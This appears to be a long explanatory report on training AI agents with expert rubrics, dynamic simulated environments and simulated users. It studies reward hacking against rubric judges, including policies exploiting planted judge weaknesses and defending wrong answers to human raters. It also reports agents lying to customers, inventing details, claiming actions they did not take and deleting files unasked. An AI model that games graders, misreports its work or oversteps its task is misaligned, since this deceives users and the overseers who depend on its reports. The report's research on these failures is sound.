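An expert can provide this kind of information without scoring every step. She could read an attempt and mark only the first serious mistake. The developer could then train on the steps before it and leave out the mistake and everything that depends on it.

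### Stepping in during a long run

An expert can also improve an attempt while it is still running. Two annotators did this with APOLLO, Fu and colleagues' system, in which an agent's machine-learning research could run for over 30 hours. Their messages reached the agent only after it had finished its current step, so the annotators could write at any time without interrupting it. They could also sleep while the agent kept working.

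The annotators tried to give advice that would help on other tasks too. For example, instead of giving the agent a finished configuration file, they would tell it to read the software's instructions on formatting data. In the fund task, telling the agent to check each price's currency against the original source would help with every later fund, whereas telling it that Nerovexa is in cents would help only once.

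The advice also helped with credit assignment. Before training, simple rules picked out steps that had produced error messages, and a language model picked out other poor steps, including those that contradicted the advice. The model being trained could still see these steps in the history, so it could learn to recover from mistakes, but it did not learn to reproduce them.

Fu and colleagues tested the advice and the filtering separately by training GLM-4.5 on different versions of the data:

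| Training data | Average score on 20 tasks (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.85 |
| Runs without advice, poor steps left out | 12.66 |
| Runs with advice, all steps included | 18.46 |
| Runs with advice, poor steps left out | 21.86 |

Removing the advice lowered the score by 9.2 points, compared with 3.4 points for removing the filter. Filtering raised the score from 1.82 to 21.48 on three tasks about designing training objectives, but lowered it from 37.22 to 27.33 on four tasks about collecting data. With so few tasks of each kind, chance may explain much of this difference.

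The trained model also kept improving until about 16 hours, while the original stopped after about four. In one task, the original checked on a job every 30 or 60 seconds and ended it while the software was still loading. The trained model waited for it to finish.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Ten of the 18 training tasks drew on the same research papers as the test, although the tasks were different. In the paper's abstract, the full method's improvement over training without human advice is 28%, but the average scores above imply 73%.

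Fu and colleagues do not report how many hours the annotators spent. Suppose an annotator checks a 30-hour run every ten minutes during four hours of script writing and every six hours during the remaining 26 hours of waiting. That makes about 28 checks, which would take 2.3 hours at five minutes each. This is a lot of time for a single attempt, but reasonable if the attempt would otherwise have failed and the model can learn from hundreds of steps in it.

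Occasional checks work best for mistakes that remain visible, such as a poor plan or an unsuitable tool. An expert is less likely to notice an agent copying "ZAR" into one cell of a spreadsheet. She may catch more mistakes like this if the agent has to stop for review at certain points, for example between collecting all the prices and calculating the fund's value.

### Recording tasks from real work

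Another way to save time is to have experts grade work that they have just done themselves. A proposal from May 2026 would collect tasks as a by-product of software engineers' normal work:

1. Before starting a job, the engineer saves a copy of the project and writes a rough note of what she intends to do.
2. She does the job as usual and saves the result.
3. A language model turns her note into a full specification and drafts criteria for a judge, which she checks.
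4. An agent attempts the job from the saved copy of the original project.
5. The judge marks the attempt, or the engineer grades it herself.

The engineer was going to do the job anyway, so the extra work is the note, the checks and any grading. She already knows the files and remembers which parts were difficult. She can also grade the agent's work fairly easily by asking whether she could have used it in place of her own. Clear failures should be quick to reject, so most of her grading time would go on borderline cases.

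Under the proposal, each grading is expected to take less than 5% of the time needed to create the task. The proposal suggests keeping the total grading time for a task close to the time needed to do the task once, which allows about 20 gradings at 5% each. For a 14-hour task, grading a group of 16 attempts would use 11.2 of the 14 hours allowed. That allowance may be enough to test a few agents or check a judge, but training would still need the judge to do most of the grading.

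Nobody has yet shown that grading would be this quick. The engineer may favour solutions that resemble hers. Her advantage will also fade as she forgets the details, so she should grade the attempts soon after finishing her own solution. In medicine, law and finance, developers would also need permission to use files about patients and clients.

Lau and colleagues used a similar approach in investment banking. Each banker based a task on a job they had done at work, completed it again with the tools available to an AI agent, and compared their result with the agent's before writing the rubric. They could then write criteria for mistakes an agent had made, as well as for those they expected.

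Recording real work also lets developers include tasks that are hard to grade. Developers tend to choose tasks that a program can check, so tasks that depend on judgement are probably under-represented in tests and training. Some work, such as exploratory research or writing a strategy, may still be too open-ended to grade with a rubric or a quick human verdict.

The full specification could also make a task too easy if it mentions problems that the engineer had to discover for herself. If the specification for the fund task said to check whether each price was in rand or cents, an agent could pass without learning to question a price. Lau and colleagues found that adding bankers' background knowledge and formatting guidance to their requests significantly improved agents' scores, so such help can hide what a model doesn't know. The specification should include what a colleague would normally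 be told, and the judge's criteria should cover anything that a good professional should discover.

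## What changes when the environment changes during the task?

The fund task was long, but its 13 files stayed the same while the agent worked, so an expert could find the pricing errors, decide what a good memo should say, and write every criterion before any agent started. In much professional work, the information changes during the task. While a model drafts our physician's discharge summary, the laboratory may report a new kidney result, or a nurse may answer the model's question in a way that changes the plan. The model's own actions can also change the situation. Once it has emailed the family doctor, it can't take the email back, and the reply may create more work.

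### Why a rubric written in advance can fail

The right action may depend on something that has not happened yet. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated smartphone whose email, calendar and other apps can change while the agent works. In one task, a user plans to view a property with a friend called Kaida. If Kaida suggests another property or time, the agent must change the appointment. A rubric that required the original appointment would penalise an agent for following the user's instructions.

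A task may also have more than one acceptable final result. In τ-bench, a widely used test, agents handle requests from airline and shop customers, and a program compares the final database with the expected one. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found a few tasks whose designers had overlooked a legitimate solution. The database check marked agents that chose this solution as failing, even where the task's written criteria accepted it.

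An agent can lie to a customer and still leave the database correct, so a check of the final result can miss some harm. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to review all the actions and customer messages of agents built on three models. Between 27% and 78% of the attempts that τ-bench counted as successes contained a violation, depending on the model and the type of task. Agents broke the company's rules, misstated them to customers, invented flight details, or claimed to have done things they had not done.

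Counting these violations also changed which model scored higher. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68% of attempts and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%. When the researchers counted only successes without violations, the rates fell to 16% for Mistral-Large-3 and 27% for Kimi-K2-Thinking. If a developer used the database check as the reward, training would reinforce the violations along with the successes.

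The researchers checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. This check doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 was also one of the three models under review.

Every violation also counts equally in these figures, however serious it is. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports violations in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. But one of the most common violations was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the test's rules without necessarily harming anyone. Someone who knows the work has to decide which violations should make an attempt lose its reward.

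### A negotiation with 243 paths

Suppose a lawyer wants to train a model to negotiate contracts. She designs a task in which the model acts for a small software company, and a second model plays the customer's lawyer. They have five points to settle: the limit on the company's liability, the payment dates, ownership of the software, the notice period, and which country's law applies. On each point, the customer may accept the company's proposal, make a counter-offer or refuse. The number of possible paths is:

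3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

Writing a rubric for each of the 243 paths would take her about 122 hours at half an hour each, and a sixth point would triple the number of paths to 729. The actual number is higher than 243 even with five points, because a counter-offer could be for any amount.

Instead, she can write rules that apply whichever path the negotiation takes. Suppose the software company will accept liability of up to $1 million and wants to be consulted about anything higher. Her rules might include these:

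| Type of rule | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | If the customer asks for liability above $1 million, consult the client before answering. | A program checks the order of the messages. |
| Prohibition | Never tell the customer how much liability the client would accept. | A judge reads every message to the customer. |
| Invariant | In every draft, the company keeps ownership of its existing software. | A judge reads every draft. |
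| Acceptable end states | A contract within the client's instructions, or a report to the client on the points still in dispute. | A judge compares the result with the instructions. |

A condition specifies what to do if a particular event occurs, and an invariant must stay true throughout the task. Suppose the agent gives away the software in its second draft and takes it back in the fourth. The signed contract would look fine, but the customer might have accepted the second draft. The judge catches this mistake by checking every draft against the invariant.

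The list of end states matters because walking away from a deal is sometimes right. If only a signed contract earned a reward, the policy could learn to concede whatever the customer wanted.

Programs can check some of these rules more reliably than a judge can. *GroundEval* (2026) describes checks on the record of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent used only information that was available at the time and that it was allowed to see. Rules can also leave the method open. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), on training models to build web applications, separates what must be on a page when it loads from what must happen after a user clicks or types, and any application that behaves correctly can pass.

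Conditions make scoring harder because some of them never arise. *DRACO* (2026) compares one fixed set of criteria for 90 long tasks with criteria written for each attempt. The judge marked the fixed criteria as not applicable 10.7% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the criteria written for each attempt. A criterion about handling time correctly did not apply to 67.6% of the attempts it was used on.

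Leaving out criteria that don't apply can distort the reward. An agent that meets three of the four criteria that apply in one negotiation scores 0.75, while an agent that meets the only criterion that applies in another scores 1. Training would favour the second attempt, although its agent may just have faced an easier customer or ended the talks before anything difficult came up. The developer can reduce this distortion by giving the simulated customer the same aims and limits in every attempt in a group. The lawyer can also require the agent to raise all five points.

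Another solution is to write criteria for each attempt, which seems to separate good attempts from bad ones better than fixed criteria do. In *DRACO*, attempts failed 26.7% of the applicable attempt-specific criteria, compared with 5.5% of the fixed ones. But a lawyer couldn't write new criteria for thousands of attempts, so a model would have to. The lawyer should still write the prohibitions and invariants herself, because a model that has just read an attempt may miss the same risk the agent missed.

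### What the expert has to build

For a task with fixed files, the expert supplies the files, the request and the rubric. For the negotiation, the lawyer has to design a small world:

- The starting state includes the draft contract, the client's instructions and the emails so far.
- Events need a time or a trigger. For example, the client might lower its liability limit on the second day, or the customer might mention a rival offer after a refusal.
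- The simulated customer needs aims, private information, points on which it will give way, and a reason to walk away.
- The agent needs a list of permitted actions. It might be free to edit drafts and write to both sides but not to sign anything.
- The acceptable end states tell the judge which results count as success.

Experts can create much of this by acting out a project. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) used this method in *APEX-Agents*, working at Mercor, the company that pays experts to write rubrics. Professionals in investment banking, consulting and law formed teams, took roles such as partner and associate, and worked on a fictional project for 5 to 10 days while one of them played the customer. They exchanged messages, did research and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides.

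The projects became 33 worlds with an average of 166 files each. Experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession, and estimated that a task would take a professional 1.8 hours on average. In all, 256 experts contributed. A world supports about 15 tasks, so the work of building it is spread across them.

However, the people are no longer involved when an agent starts work. Each task is a single request, and under its instructions the agent cannot ask for help or clarification. The researchers also turned off web search so that they could repeat the tests under the same conditions. The agent can change the files, but no colleague replies and no customer changes their mind. *APEX-Agents* therefore tests whether an agent can find its way around the files left from a realistic project, but not whether it can take part in one that is still under way.

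The best of the eight agents tested, which ran the older model Gemini 3 Flash, met every criterion in 24.0% of its attempts. The judge saw each agent's output and a log of what it had changed, but not the steps it took. The judge's marks matched the experts' in 98.5% of 747 cases that both had marked.

Agents also deleted files in 36 of the 30,720 attempts, although no task asked for this. The rubrics cover only the requirements for the output, so a deletion might not lower an attempt's score. An invariant such as "deletes no files" would apply to all 480 tasks, and a program could check it from the log.

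### Training in a simulated company

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, went further and trained a model in a world that changes as the agent acts. Surge AI, the company behind *DAYJOB*, built a fictional online seller of computer parts, where the agent works in customer support. The world contains more than 2,500 records, including orders, warranties and stock levels, and the agent has 23 tools. If the agent processes a return, its later searches will show the change.

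The experts who designed the tasks and filled in the records also included flaws found in real company data, such as missing entries and conflicting times. One search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate whether there are more. When asked to find every November order for a product, GPT-5.2 received ten orders, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list.

Mehta and colleagues trained the model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks. It made 16 attempts at each, and each attempt had its own copy of the company, so one attempt's changes could not affect another. A judge then compared the agent's final response with an expert's rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria met. After a single pass through the tasks, the model did better both on new Corecraft tasks and on tests from outside Corecraft:

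| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, 150 unseen tasks (all criteria met) | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL, calling one tool | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL, calling several tools at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-bench, shop customers | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The result on Toolathlon is the most interesting because its tasks, such as managing servers and grading coursework, have little to do with selling computer parts. The share of these tasks the model solved in all three test runs also rose, from 9.3% to 17.6%. After training, the model took 33.2 turns per task instead of 27.9, which may mean it checked its work more.

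But Mehta and colleagues did not also train the same model in a simpler world or with rubrics written without experts, so the gains may come from practice at using tools rather than from the realism or the experts. As with *DAYJOB*, Surge also has a commercial interest in the result. The judge marked only the final response, so training would not have discouraged harm done earlier in the task that the response did not reveal.

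### Events that do not wait for the agent

An agent can take any amount of time to think if its environment changes only when it acts. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind *Gaia2*, gives the example of VendingBench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending business. Time passes only when the agent acts, and new events such as purchases arrive together each simulated morning.

In *Gaia2*, the clock keeps running while the model thinks. In one task, the agent must ask colleagues which of them will order a cab, then order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The agent may be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

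Each task's writer drew it as a graph of events. An arrow from one event to another means the second can happen only after the first, and the writer can add a delay. The writer also lists the actions a correct solution needs. A program then compares everything the agent changed with this list, checking the details, order and timing of each action. The agent can read any amount without penalty. On 450 attempts that people had labelled, this method agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a model judging without these checks.

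Checking each action also reveals mistakes that the agent later corrected. If it puts a meeting on the wrong day and then moves it, the final calendar is right, but the list of actions shows the error.

GPT-5, set to reason at length, had the highest overall score of the models tested, 42.1%, but scored 0% on the timed tasks. It scored 34.4% on them when the clock was stopped while it was thinking, so slowness explains much of the failure. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be faster. Experts who set deadlines should still make them realistic, because a policy trained with no time pressure may learn to think for too long, while one trained with severe time pressure may learn to skip important checks.

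The method suits tasks with one clearly correct set of actions. If the author expected a message in one chat app and the agent sends it in another, the attempt fails. Authors also plan later events only for the expected path, and when the checking program runs during a task, the next stage begins only if the agent passed the previous one. A negotiator has to recover from bad offers and misunderstandings, and a policy can't practise this if the task ends at the first mistake. The lawyer therefore needs a simulated customer that can respond to moves she didn't plan for.

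### How realistic are simulated people?

Language models can play such a customer, but they tend to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models as customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. An agent running GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer and in up to 77.8% when models did.

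Human customers tended to give information a little at a time, unlike the models simulating them. A person might write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a model might give her full name, email address, order number and order date at once. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. People also complained when something went wrong, while models often changed the subject politely. A policy trained with these simulated customers would get little practice at asking for missing facts or dealing with anger.

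Neither choosing a more capable model nor telling the model how people behave reliably made the simulation more realistic. In a test of only 50 tasks, some of GPT-5-mini's habits became more human when the researchers gave it instructions based on their findings, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Training simulated users on real conversations may make them more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulated users trained this way and reports that assistants did substantially worse with them. But a lower score does not prove that a simulation is realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour, and agents did worse with them than with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions. If a simulated customer fails to give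 the right destination, for example, the agent can't book the right flight.

The choice of simulator can also affect which tasks look hard and whose needs the agent learns to meet. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users made moderately difficult tasks look too easy and difficult ones look too hard. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

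Real customers cannot replace the expert as judge. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the attempts that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some may have noticed real faults in the check, but others may have been pleased with a refund that the company's rules forbid, since customers may not know the rules.

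Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller, varied set of tasks. Our lawyer could play the customer in ten negotiations and compare them with ten simulated ones. If the simulated customer gives in after one refusal but she holds out through four, she should change its instructions before training begins.

### Live systems and simulations

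Training with real customers and hospital records would expose the model to surprises that no author thought of, but a live system can't be reset. GRPO needs resets because it compares several attempts from the same starting point, and a real customer can't negotiate the same contract 16 times without remembering the earlier attempts. A policy in training also makes many mistakes, and in a live system one of them could send a patient the wrong drug or bind a client to a bad contract.

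A simulation avoids this harm and can restart from exactly the same state. Froger and colleagues' environments also repeat the same events if the starting state and random seed stay the same. However, a simulation contains only what its designers put into it, including their mistakes. Cao and colleagues found that τ-bench's simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that approved an action, so the agent had no chance to act. Some of these attempts counted as successes by accident.

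Task authors can deliberately add some disruptions. Froger and colleagues made tools fail at random and sent the agent irrelevant messages. This prepares a policy for the kinds of problems that task authors anticipate, but not for those they don't, such as a customer who turns out to be negotiating with a competitor at the same time.

A recording of a real negotiation is a useful compromise until the agent does something the recorded negotiator didn't. After that, the recording can't show how the customer would have replied, so a simulated customer has to reply instead.

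Another compromise is to let the model see a live negotiation and draft each reply, while the lawyer decides what to send. The model then responds to real events but can't cause harm directly. Each event happens only once and takes some of the lawyer's time, so this can't provide the thousands of attempts that training may need. But she can use it to find what the simulation lacks, and add each surprise to the simulation as a new event.

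### Standards that expire

A profession's standards can change while the simulated world stays the same. In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises doctors on preventive care, recommended daily low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties with a raised risk of heart disease. In 2022, it made this an individual decision and advised people aged 60 or over not to start taking aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. A rubric based on the old advice would now reward some answers that it should penalise.

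Legal standards can change even faster. In April 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a ban on most non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining competitors. The ban was due to start that September, but a federal court set it aside in August. A criterion requiring memos to warn clients about the coming ban would have been correct for only four months.

Long rubrics are especially likely to become outdated. If each of 50 criteria independently had a 2% chance of becoming outdated in a year, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. In practice, one new guideline may affect many criteria at once. The expert should therefore record the source and date of each criterion that depends on a rule, so that the developer can find all the affected criteria when the rule changes.

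Chen and colleagues distinguish lasting criteria, such as factual accuracy and safety, from detailed ones that may need updating as a model improves. This distinction also helps when laws change. The criterion "Applies the current law on non-compete agreements" will stay valid, but a grader has to know the current law to check it. A grader can easily check "Warns that the ban starts in September", although that criterion will soon be out of date.

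The lawyer can get the benefits of both by writing the lasting criterion and keeping the current law in a separate, dated document for the judge. When the law changes, she updates one document instead of every rubric. The developer can put the same legal sources in the agent's environment and create versions of the task in which the law differs. The agent then has to look up the rule to pass every version, because a single memorised rule will be wrong in some of them.

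Every simulated world also needs a date. A task set in June 2024 should still reward a warning about the coming ban, because the court had not yet ruled. The developer can keep such a task if the agent can see the date, but should add a version set after the ruling, in which the warning is wrong. Chen and colleagues caution that changing the criteria makes it harder to compare models trained at different times, so the developer should also keep the old rubric and score the models being compared on the same version of it.

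Updating a rubric does not change a model that has already trained on it. If the model still recommends aspirin based on the old advice, the developer has to train it again on the affected tasks, which they can identify from the recorded sources.

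## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard on expert criteria?

A rubric can be up to date and rank models sensibly in a test, yet still fail when it is used as a reward in training. Its author wrote it with certain kinds of drafts in mind, and training leads the model to write drafts unlike any she saw. Training also favours attempts that the judge overrates.

Suppose a policy writes 16 discharge summaries that each meet five of our physician's ten criteria, and the judge has a 10% chance of marking each missed criterion as met. These errors do little harm in an evaluation, because they raise the average score by only about half a criterion. But training compares the summaries with one another, and there is a 74% chance that the top-scoring one has credit for at least two criteria it missed. That summary gets the largest advantage even though all 16 are equally good.

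Random mistakes like these should largely cancel out over many attempts. But if a feature reliably misleads the judge into giving higher scores, training makes it more common, as with the sentence "follow-up has been arranged". This is reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task well.

### Credit for criteria that the work does not meet

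*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of reward hacking. The judge may credit criteria that an answer does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from *RubricHub*, Li and colleagues' automated pipeline. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used) and one with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B).

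A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers with the same rubrics but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
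| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, the panel considered about two-thirds of the policy's new credit undeserved. Undeserved credit rose similarly for policies with two and four times as many parameters, so the problem was not limited to the smallest model.

The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, which was not used in this training. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the judge kept giving it higher marks. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

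The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, its members' macro F1 scores ranged from 79.4% to 81.3%. The strong training judge did about as well, at 80%, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75%.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by type. Three errors were about equally common, and each could affect our physician's rubric:

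| Judge's error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Gives the blood thinner's dose and explains why the hospital started it | The dose, but no reason |
| Counts implied content as stated | 34.6% | States that the hospital stopped the aspirin | A list of current medicines without aspirin |
| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | Asks the family doctor to check kidney function within two weeks | A recommendation for "regular monitoring" |

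The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes an extreme form called vacuous credit, where an answer gets credit for a criterion despite containing nothing that the criterion requires. In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model notes only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

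To test whether judge models check for the content a criterion requires, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything a given criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, the judges credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Some of the original answers may never have contained the required content, but in that case the judge was wrong to credit them in the first place.

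Expert-written criteria don't seem to prevent the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found with model-written rubrics. Fan and Yoon trained a policy on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, and the policy's reward rose while a panel of three stronger judges gave its answers lower scores.

### How quickly a policy finds a weakness

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which weaknesses a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a controlled environment with weaknesses they had planted themselves:

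reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has the planted feature

The feature was certain words, good wishes to the reader, self-praise or a particular layout. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on health conversations and on instruction-following tasks, with one feature per run. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the feature, and its total reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell.

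The policy began exploiting a feature the judge favored as early as step 68 in one run and as late as step 478 in another. The timing depended on how often the feature already appeared in good answers. On health questions, good wishes were initially about as common in good answers as in poor ones, and the policy began to exploit them at step 68. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and exploitation began at step 460. This is probably because reinforcing good answers also reinforces whatever else they contain. A judge's weakness may therefore be most dangerous when it favors something that often accompanies good work, such as a long list of medicines.

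Training with the ordinary judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Several of the affected models still scored about as well as before on Arena-Hard, a general test that relies on an AI judge's preferences. A developer who checked only a test like this could miss the damage.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly could reward worse work. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model that they had trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the untrained model's. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without rubrics, on a scale of 1 to 7, show what had changed:

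| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should include and 8.6% to errors or content it should avoid. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Adding a fact or disclaimer could earn points, and few criteria penalised it if it was wrong.

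Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. HealthBench's physicians gave more weight to things to avoid, but still only 22.5%.

The comparison without rubrics has its own bias, because the panel had instructions to mark down long lists containing several errors. No physicians compared the answers. Longer, less accurate answers accompanied higher rubric scores, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with more balanced rubrics, so the results don't show that the balance of criteria caused the decline.

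### Telling excellent work from good work

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that over-optimisation comes mainly from misjudging the best outputs. They start from a standard result for training that limits how far a policy can move from the original model:

new probability of an attempt ∝ original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how strongly training holds the policy back. A smaller β means harder training.

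Suppose a policy is equally likely to write four summaries whose true quality is 20, 40, 80 and 100, an average of 60. If the judge's scores are correct, training raises the average. The gain shrinks if the judge swaps the scores of two summaries:

| Judge's mistake | Average quality after light training (β = 100) | Average quality after hard training (β = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 91.8 |
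| Swaps the two worst | 69.0 | 91.3 |
| Swaps the two best | 68.4 | 83.0 |

Swapping the two best summaries in the ranking lowers quality more than swapping the two worst. The drop is nearly twice as large under light training and about 20 times as large under hard training. The gap widens because the heavily trained model writes one of the two best summaries 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a judge that ranks only the best 10% of outputs correctly can be enough to get close to the best possible results.

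Rubrics often fail here because two strong answers meet all the same criteria and tie. To break these ties, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each question, compare two strong answers and turn their differences into new or revised criteria. In one medical case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer recommended.

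They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on rubrics that they had refined in different ways. On health questions, they compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same model, and also tested it on HealthBench:

| Answers used to refine the rubrics | Preferred to Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6% |
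| Four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Results in finance followed the same order. When trained for longer, policies using unrefined rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those using the most refined rubrics did not decline until much later.

These results suggest showing experts strong, varied drafts that score the same on the current rubric. Our physician could easily reject a summary that continues the aspirin, but her rubric already covers that error. She would add more by explaining why she prefers one of two summaries that both earn full marks. The policy may rarely write such summaries early in training, so the developer can get them from stronger models. Weaker drafts are still useful, because comparing them led somewhat more often to new penalties and corrections of basic errors.

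No human experts took part in this test, and GPT-4.1 both refined the rubrics and decided which answers were better. The HealthBench results are more independent. Experts have plenty of room to improve on GPT-4.1's work, since scoring with even the best refined rubrics identified the better of two strong answers less than half the time, counting ties as errors.

### When people are the judges

People can also overrate a policy's work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a policy against a model of people's preferences. One policy answered questions about long passages, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, without knowing whether the policy wrote it before or after training.

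After training, people approved more of the model's answers, by 6.0 points with one reward and 9.4 with another, and more of its programs, by 14.3 points, but the work was barely more correct. With one of the rewards, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests people wrote to check them.

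For the questions, the training reward came from models of judgements by people other than the time-limited judges. For the programs, it came from the two easiest tests for each problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the 2024 study's training setup that made it unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They repeated only one experiment, so the effect may still be real, but the 2024 results are now weak evidence that ordinary training makes models more misleading.

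### How well do the remedies work?

Good direct evidence supports using a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it greatly reduced undeserved credit and cut the fall in overall quality by more than half in both subjects. But the panel still preferred the untrained model when it judged without rubrics. A strong judge can also share weaknesses with the judge used for evaluation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic judges, describes policies that were trained with reasoning judges and learned to write answers that also fooled the evaluation judge.

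Combining several judges should help if they make different mistakes, since an answer would have to fool all of them. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this because they used their panel only for evaluation. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested randomly leaving out about 30% or 50% of the criteria during training. Every attempt in a group was scored on the same remaining criteria, so that the rewards stayed comparable. This reduced reward hacking at three model sizes, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and kept the answers from becoming repetitive. The policies' best scores were no higher than with full rubrics, so the method seems to protect gains rather than add to them. It also cannot supply a criterion that nobody wrote. Our physician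 might want to exempt the aspirin criterion, because otherwise up to half the groups would train without it.

The case for criteria that each check a single point is less direct. If a six-point criterion requires both the drug's dose and the reason for it, a lenient judge may give all six points for the dose alone. Splitting it into two three-point criteria limits the undeserved credit to three points. This should help with the most common error that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to write criteria this way but did not test the instruction separately.

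Fan and Yoon offer some evidence that clearer wording helps. During training, their method rewrites ambiguous criteria (for example, "considers the patient's location" becomes "asks for the patient's location") and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often misses. It also limits each criterion's credit to the lowest of three scores: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. With Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on HealthBench's hardest questions to 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Keeping the original wording and weights lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2.

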